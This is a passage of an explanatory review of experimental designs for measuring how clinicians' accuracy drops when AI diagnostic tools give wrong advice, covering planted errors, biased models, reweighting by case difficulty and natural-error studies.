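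Radiologists missed fewer of the wrongly labelled cancers in the session with boxes than in the matching session without them (20.7% against 33.0%, p = .04). No box appeared on these four X-rays, because the program had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes was always last, so practice with the X-rays or growing doubts about the AI might equally explain the improvement. The researchers did vary the order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions. The false-alarm rate was 5.5 points higher when radiologists thought the AI's results would be kept on file rather than deleted (p = .03), which suggests that some of them agreed with the program to avoid a record of overruling it.

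A crossed version of this experiment would also have given some of the radiologists correct labels for the 12 X-rays. Because this experiment did not, it can't show how much correct advice would have helped on the eight healthy chests, where there was the most room for improvement.

### Correct advice as the control

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in which the control group also received AI advice. The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups of 22 and gave them all the same six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations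 for three of the cases.

This is half of a crossed design. Three cases exist in two versions, so case difficulty doesn't bias the comparison, but one group gets all the incorrect versions. If that group were less able, the effect of incorrect advice would look larger than it is. Random allocation makes a large imbalance unlikely, but one is still possible with 22 physicians per group. The three unaltered cases offer a check, because the groups should score about the same on them.

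Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The mean score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group given advice with errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The control group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the other group's 76.1% of the time, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

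These averages seem to cover all six cases, since the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes a case-by-case comparison of the groups that does not single out the altered cases. If so, the averages understate the effect of the errors, because both groups received the same advice on three of the cases. If the groups performed equally well on those three, the unadjusted difference in first-choice accuracy, 14.4 points overall, would be about 29 points on the cases with errors. Also, the errors could have misled only the participants who consulted the chatbot, about 70% of each group according to NEJM Clinician.

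Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors "significantly degrade" physicians' performance. The trial had no group without AI, so its comparison cannot distinguish physicians who were misled by the errors from those who would have failed the case alone and needed correct advice to get it right. The scoring may add to the difference between the groups, because physicians earn points under the registered scoring for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and sensible next steps, all of which a physician in the control group could have taken from the chatbot's answer.

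An American trial that Sánchez describes gives some idea of how large the lost help might be. Fifty physicians worked through similar written cases, and their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). If correct advice had helped as little in Pakistan, most of the difference there would be harm from the incorrect advice. But correct advice may have helped more in Pakistan, because physicians there could read recommendations prepared for each case, which are easier to copy than answers from a chatbot they have to question themselves, as in the American trial.

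The control advice may also have contained mistakes. Qazi and colleagues call it "error-free", but the registration describes it only as having no deliberately introduced errors. Any mistakes ChatGPT made on its own would have reached both groups and narrowed the difference between them.

As Sánchez points out, all 44 physicians had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether untrained ones would have done worse. It is still sometimes read as evidence that training in AI doesn't work.

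### Errors that follow a rule

Experimenters can also use a rule to determine which cases get incorrect advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 US clinicians judged whether patients in acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias tied to an attribute of the patient or the X-ray. About half of the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

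Without AI, 73% of clinicians' diagnoses were correct. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The Hospitalist reports that the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Without explanations, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

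A rule that ignores the X-ray removes the most direct link between a model's errors and the difficulty of the case. If a model reports pneumonia in every patient over 80, it will be wrong about an 85-year-old without pneumonia whether the X-ray is clear or shows an ambiguous shadow. A model that reads the X-ray is more likely to be wrong when the shadow is ambiguous.

Incorrect advice can still be indirectly linked to case difficulty, because the attribute that triggers it may make cases harder. Very old patients often have several illnesses with overlapping signs. Clinicians may also share the model's bias and suspect pneumonia in an 85-year-old whatever the X-ray shows. The rule gives wrong advice only for old patients without pneumonia, whom these clinicians would also misdiagnose without advice. A rule triggered by poor image quality would have a stronger link to difficulty, because blur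 makes findings harder for anyone to see.

Whether this matters for the 11.3-point loss depends on the 73% baseline, which is an average over the cases that clinicians saw without AI. The comparison is fair if those cases were as hard as the ones with biased predictions. Randomly rotating the same cases through both conditions would ensure this. If the biased predictions were concentrated on particular kinds of patient, the loss could partly reflect a difference in case difficulty.

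The group's later study of natural errors, described at the beginning, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Jabbour and colleagues measured the 12-point loss against unaided accuracy on the same subset of decisions. Unaided clinicians did better on the remaining decisions, so a baseline averaged over all decisions would have made the loss look larger. The bias from a rule is probably smaller, because a rule does not select for ambiguous cases.

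The comparison between clinicians with and without explanations doesn't depend on the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, so the two groups should have faced equally hard cases. The explanations reduced the loss by only about two points, although they showed that the biased models relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a laboratory experiment, shows how researchers can account for case difficulty even when a rule assigns incorrect advice to hard cases. Participants classified 60 artificial tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which are among the hardest to classify because the two colours are nearly balanced. Another group judged the same 60 samples without AI, which provides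 the unaided accuracy for those ten. The set also included ten samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, and the AI was always right about these. They are just as close to an even mix, so unless people lean towards one answer, they form a matched comparison without the need to estimate difficulty.

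## Whether assigned errors can stand in for natural ones

Experimenters may assign wrong outputs to different cases from those a real program gets wrong. If wrong outputs reduce readers' accuracy more on some cases than on others, the average loss of accuracy from assigned errors may differ from the loss a hospital should expect from the program it buys.

### The objection

The objection's first premise is that natural errors concentrate on hard cases. They often do, but the emergency fractures showed that they don't always. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that its model gave good advice overall on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did worse on complex cases. Physicians who decided complex cases without the model also did poorly, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments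 per case.

The next step in the objection is that the loss from a wrong output depends on how hard the case is. If experimenters place errors without regard to difficulty, their average loss weights easy and hard cases by their shares of the test set, but a hospital needs an average weighted by their shares of the program's own errors. The two averages would agree if natural errors had the same mix of easy and hard cases as the test set, or if the loss were the same on every case.

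Earlier sections treated difficulty as a confounder, because it makes readers less accurate on AI-wrong cases even if the AI has no effect on them. Here it is an effect modifier, which means it changes the size of the AI's effect. Randomising the advice removes confounding by difficulty, but readers may still respond differently to wrong output on easy and hard cases. Similarly, a randomised drug trial in young adults gives a fair estimate for young adults, but the drug may work less well in old age.

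### Whether readers lose more on hard cases

A radiologist who sees a large tumour has little reason to believe a program that calls the scan clear, but one who is unsure about a faint shadow may let the program decide. By this argument, assigning errors mostly to easy cases will understate the harm that the program's errors cause.

But a reader can only lose a right answer that she would have given alone. Let h be the difficulty of a case, and s(h) the probability that a reader who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong output. If wrong output never corrects a reader who would have been wrong, the same-case loss is:

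loss = (1 − h) × s(h)

Suppose, for illustration, that s(h) equals h, so that readers defer more as cases get harder. The loss is then 9 points on a case that 10% of readers get wrong alone, 25 points on a case that half get wrong, and 9 points on a case that 90% get wrong. The loss rises and then falls, even though deference keeps rising. Assigned errors can therefore understate or overstate the harm, depending on how hard the cases are that the program gets wrong on its own.

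Some early evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. In their first experiment, with 340 participants, explanations made no difference to overreliance (agreement with a wrong AI) on easy mazes. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation relied on wrong answers less than people who saw only the AI's answer. In another experiment, people also overrelied less when they were paid more for correct answers.

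These results support the idea that difficulty modifies deference, and suggest that the size of the effect depends on what else the program displays. But a hard maze mostly takes more effort to solve, whereas a cancer that doesn't show on a mammogram stays hidden however long the radiologist looks. The limit on how much accuracy readers can lose therefore matters more in medicine.

The clinical evidence is mixed. On Bernstein's altered chest X-rays, false "Normal" labels added 18 to 30 points to the miss rate for cancers that radiologists almost never missed alone. This counts against the idea that readers easily reject wrong output on obvious cases. People also don't always feel uncertain when a case is hard. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the news site ynet, describes an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly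 but remained very confident. Readers who don't notice that a case is hard have no special reason to rely on the AI.

Readers who notice that a case is difficult may trust the AI less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported lower trust in the AI's recommendation when they found the diagnosis harder. But a wrong recommendation may itself have made a case feel difficult by contradicting the participant's own thinking. Reported trust is also a poor guide to deference, because participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

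The knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues allows a closer test. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's output and could then change it. By the repository's grades, the classifier was wrong on 8 of the 23 knees that the expert panel later called doubtful and on 7 of the other 27. The published percentages imply that when the classifier was wrong, students ended up agreeing with it in about 59% of readings of the doubtful knees and 44% of readings of the others, which looks like greater deference on doubtful images.

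The changes of mind suggest that students were no more likely to defer to wrong outputs on the doubtful knees than on the others. After seeing the output, students changed a right answer to a wrong one 26 times on the doubtful knees and 33 times on the others. If all these changes followed wrong outputs, students gave up about one in seven of their right answers in each group of knees. The extra agreement on doubtful knees came from students who had already made the same mistake as the classifier. Committing to an answer first may have made students less willing to change it, so clinicians who see the output from the start could behave differently.

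Another experiment seems to show a very strong effect of difficulty. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. With the assistant, the doctors' accuracy was 44 points higher on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower on the easiest quarter.

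However, the researchers measured difficulty from the same unaided consultations they used as the baseline, with only about three per case. Regression to the mean would therefore make the assistant look helpful on the cases ranked hardest and harmful on those ranked easiest. The researchers treat the result as exploratory. The result also combines correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't show how the loss from incorrect ones varies with difficulty. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, similarly found that medical students gained most from AI where their own accuracy was weakest, which is also where they had the most room to improve.

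### Reweighting the losses

If experimenters know the loss on easy and on hard cases, they can combine the two in the proportions that apply to a real program. Take the two-class set of cancers used earlier, in which 80% were easy but only 41% of the software's misses fell on easy cancers and 59% on difficult ones. Suppose that wrong output costs readers 10 points on easy cases and 30 on difficult ones. The average losses are:

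- Errors assigned at random: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 30 = 14 points
- Natural errors: 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 30 = about 22 points

The experiment with random errors would understate the harm from this program by more than a third, even though it would measure the loss in each class correctly. If readers instead lost 30 points on easy cases and 10 on difficult ones, perhaps because they rarely read the difficult ones correctly anyway, the experiment would overstate the harm, with an average loss of 26 points from random errors compared with about 18 from natural ones.

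Reweighting works only if, within each class of measured difficulty, readers lose as much accuracy on the program's own errors as on the errors that the experimenters assigned. This condition can fail when a class mixes easier and harder cases, a problem that also affects the index t(x). If the program fails mainly on the hardest of the "difficult" cancers, readers may have much less than 30 points of accuracy to lose on them.

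An AI's missed cancers and false alarms can affect readers differently even when the cases are equally hard to read unaided, because only a false alarm draws attention to a place on the image. Experimenters should therefore reweight the two types of error separately.

The loss also depends on the reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, all three reader groups found the falsely marked vessels about equally easy to dismiss without AI, but only the inexperienced readers changed their ratings significantly when they saw the AI's false alarms. Weights based on difficulty alone would have predicted similar changes in all three groups.

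Other work suggests similar differences between people. Participants in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* were about equally accurate without AI on the art and dermatology tasks, but the average score for keeping a right answer when given misleading advice was 0.67 in art and 0.85 in dermatology. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience and more belief in their own ability depended less on the AI. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts deferred to wrong diagnoses while clinicians caught the errors. A hospital therefore can't take losses measured among trainees, reweight them by difficulty and apply them to its consultants.

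Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If 60 errors were assigned at random to the set of cancers above, about 48 would fall on easy cases and 12 on difficult ones, but those 12 would carry 59% of the weight in the average. If the loss varied between cases with a standard deviation of 25 points, reweighting would raise the standard error of the average from about 3.2 points to 4.5. Experimenters who know the program's error pattern can avoid this by placing about 25 errors on easy cases and 35 on difficult ones. The average then needs no reweighting, and its standard error is about 3.2 points.

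To find how a program's natural errors are spread across easy and hard cases, researchers first have to run the program on a representative set of cases and collect unaided readings to measure difficulty. Many experiments use invented advice with no real program behind it, so their results have no natural mix of errors to match.

### Outputs that are wrong by one category

Assigned errors can be implausible even when they are placed on the right cases. A program that misses a faint tumour might rate it slightly too low, whereas an experimenter who reverses the output may produce a mistake that no real program would make. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by keeping their errors small in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*).

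According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations in three rounds at least a month apart: alone, then with AI, then with AI plus heatmaps of the areas the model relied on. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like categories by one step without telling the radiologists. In half of the shifted readings, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding, and the researchers counted how often she followed it. In the other half, she saw it afterwards, and they counted how often she changed a correct first impression to match it.

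| When the shifted category appeared | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After a first impression | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Radiologists often disagree with each other by one category, and a program makes the same kind of error when its score falls just on the wrong side of a boundary. A one-step shift is therefore less likely to reveal the experiment, and harder for an expert to dismiss at a glance, than a larger one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues moved their risk estimates by 33 to 80 percentage points, and their advanced residents lost almost no accuracy. With one-step shifts, even the two most experienced radiologists followed the AI in 30% of the readings where its category came first. The studies used different measures, and the 30% figure comes from only two radiologists, but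 large errors may well make experienced readers look less prone to following a wrong AI than they are.

Small shifts also make deference harder to measure. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring categories will sometimes choose the shifted one without seeing the AI's suggestion, so the 36.1% in the first row includes agreement that the AI did not cause. The unaided round provides a baseline, because the same radiologists read the same examinations without the AI. If they had chosen the shifted category 20% of the time when reading alone, deference would account for about 16 of the 36 percentage points.

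The second row comes closer to measuring deference, since it counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one after the AI's category appeared. But its denominator includes readings in which the first impression was already wrong. If 86% of first impressions were right, radiologists changed about 39% of those to wrong answers.

Not every shift changes the patient's care. Moving a finding from "probably benign" to "suspicious" can lead to a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan, but moving it from "negative" to "benign" normally leaves the woman in routine screening. A shift can also correct the AI if its original category was one step off, so the researchers needed either to alter correct outputs only or to check each altered output against the reference standard.

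The heatmaps may also have revealed the errors. If the researchers changed the category but kept the model's original heatmap, a radiologist could have seen a bright patch over a mass now rated harmless. If the model had actually failed to detect the mass, its heatmap probably wouldn't have highlighted it. Heatmaps might therefore help radiologists less with natural errors than with these assigned ones.

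The order of the rounds could also explain the improvement. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, on examinations they had already read twice and after a whole round with an unreliable AI. The raw counts in the first row give an odds ratio of about 0.38 for following the AI with heatmaps rather than without, but the published adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, a smaller effect.

### Two real programs that disagree

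Researchers can avoid inventing errors by running two real programs on every case. Where one is right and the other wrong, they randomly show each reader one of the two outputs. Both outputs come from software that examined the case, and any heatmap or confidence score fits the output it accompanies. Comparing the two groups of readers measures the total influence of the advice, and adding a third group that reads without AI shows how much of that influence is harm from wrong advice and how much is help from right advice.

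This design leaves out the cases that both programs get wrong, which are likely to be the hardest. Suppose two programs each miss 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones in the earlier set of 1,000, and fail independently within each class. The usable set will then contain about 104 easy cancers and 97 difficult ones that exactly one program missed, so difficult cases make up 48% of it, compared with 59% of either program's errors. With losses of 10 points on easy cases and 30 on difficult ones, the average loss would be just under 20 points instead of 22.

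Both programs miss the same 38 or so cancers, and 34 of those are difficult. Programs trained on similar images would probably share more errors, so the experiment would leave out more of the cases on which they fail. Researchers could still have readers judge the shared failures with and without AI. This would measure the harm from incorrect output on those cases, but not how much correct output would have helped.

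If one program is much weaker than the other, its errors may look nothing like those of the product a hospital wants to assess. Two versions of the same product would be a better pair, since they share a screen layout and readers could not easily tell them apart. The cases that the older version gets wrong and the newer one gets right would show how readers respond to the older version's natural errors, but only those its makers have fixed.

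The 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues comes close to this design because it used standard and biased models, but the biased model's errors were still assigned.

### Natural errors with an unaided arm

A study can answer the objection most directly by leaving the program's errors on the cases where they occurred and comparing aided with unaided readings. The loss then needs no reweighting for difficulty, provided the study's errors are a fair sample of those the program makes.

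The unaided arm in the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues helps separate deference from shared error. In that arm, the assistant still analysed the consultations but kept its suggestions hidden from the doctors. Doctors' first diagnosis matched an incorrect suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. Most of what might have looked like over-reliance was therefore error that the doctors and the assistant shared, and the remainder is too uncertain to establish that the doctors deferred.

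The published counts also allow an estimate of the same-case loss, assuming that when the assistant was right, a doctor's first diagnosis was correct only if it matched the suggestion. Under that assumption, when the assistant was wrong, doctors working alone were correct in 14 of 47 consultations (30%), and doctors who saw its suggestions were correct in 6 of 51 (12%). The loss is 18 percentage points out of a possible 30, so on cases this hard, wrong suggestions may have led doctors to miss more than half of the diagnoses they would have gotten right alone. Chance could have made this estimate much too high or too low.

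Even here, the two groups of errors may not be fully comparable. The assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions brought out, and seeing its prompts could change what the doctor asked. With the same doctor and simulated patient, it might have made an error in one condition and a correct suggestion in the other. Programs that read a fixed image avoid this problem because their output is the same whether or not anyone sees it.

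A bigger obstacle is that a good program makes few errors, so researchers usually have to select cases on which it failed, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms. This keeps each error with the case on which the program made it, but makes errors far more common than in practice. The results also apply to only one version of the program, and an update may remove the errors studied and introduce others.

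### How error rates and suspicion change readers

The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms (47%) in the study by Taib and colleagues, on 98 of the 260 consultations (38%) in the Spanish experiment, and on 12 of the 40 test mammograms (30%) in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their 30% error rate is far above what a deployed system would produce. They present their results as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that this influence can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

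A high error rate gives readers less reason to trust a program's output. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the program missed 14 cancers and correctly cleared only 6 normal mammograms, so 14 of its 20 negative outputs were wrong. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a negative output is nearly always right, and radiologists have much more reason to accept it. Clauser, in an editorial quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a decline after a software update. The readers in the Taib study had little experience of working with AI. Laboratory studies could therefore understate how much radiologists defer to a program after years of relying on it.

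Experimenters can also create trust artificially. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which, as Sánchez notes, established the system's credibility. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* were not told whether the AI had passed any tests, and the paper suggests they probably assumed that it had and that it was free of errors. Either condition might produce more deference than there would be among hospital staff who knew the AI's record.

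Suspicion works in the other direction, because a reader who believes that the researchers planted errors may start looking for them. Bernstein and colleagues left out one radiologist for this reason, after he or she guessed that the experiment was about behaviour. Asking readers afterwards what they suspected helps, but the question itself will make some of them suspicious. Researchers can also randomise the order of the cases and check whether readers follow the last few wrong outputs less often than the first few.

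Expectations set before the test may matter less than errors noticed during it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists one of three videos, about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos had little effect on how far the radiologists followed the AI's suggestions. In the vignette study of clinicians' trust, by contrast, participants who trusted one recommendation less also tended to trust the next one less. The researchers don't claim that lower trust in one caused lower trust in the next, since some participants may have been more sceptical throughout.

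Random assignment has a further drawback if noticed errors do reduce trust. Readers in these experiments usually get no feedback, so they learn that the AI is unreliable mainly by recognising its mistakes, which is likely to happen on easy cases. In the reweighting example, 48 of 60 random errors fall on easy cases, compared with about 25 of 60 natural ones. The extra obvious mistakes could make readers more sceptical of the AI on difficult cases too. The study would then underestimate the loss on difficult cases, and reweighting would not correct this. Researchers could test for this effect by giving two groups of readers the same errors on difficult cases but different numbers of errors on easy ones, then comparing the groups' losses on the difficult cases.
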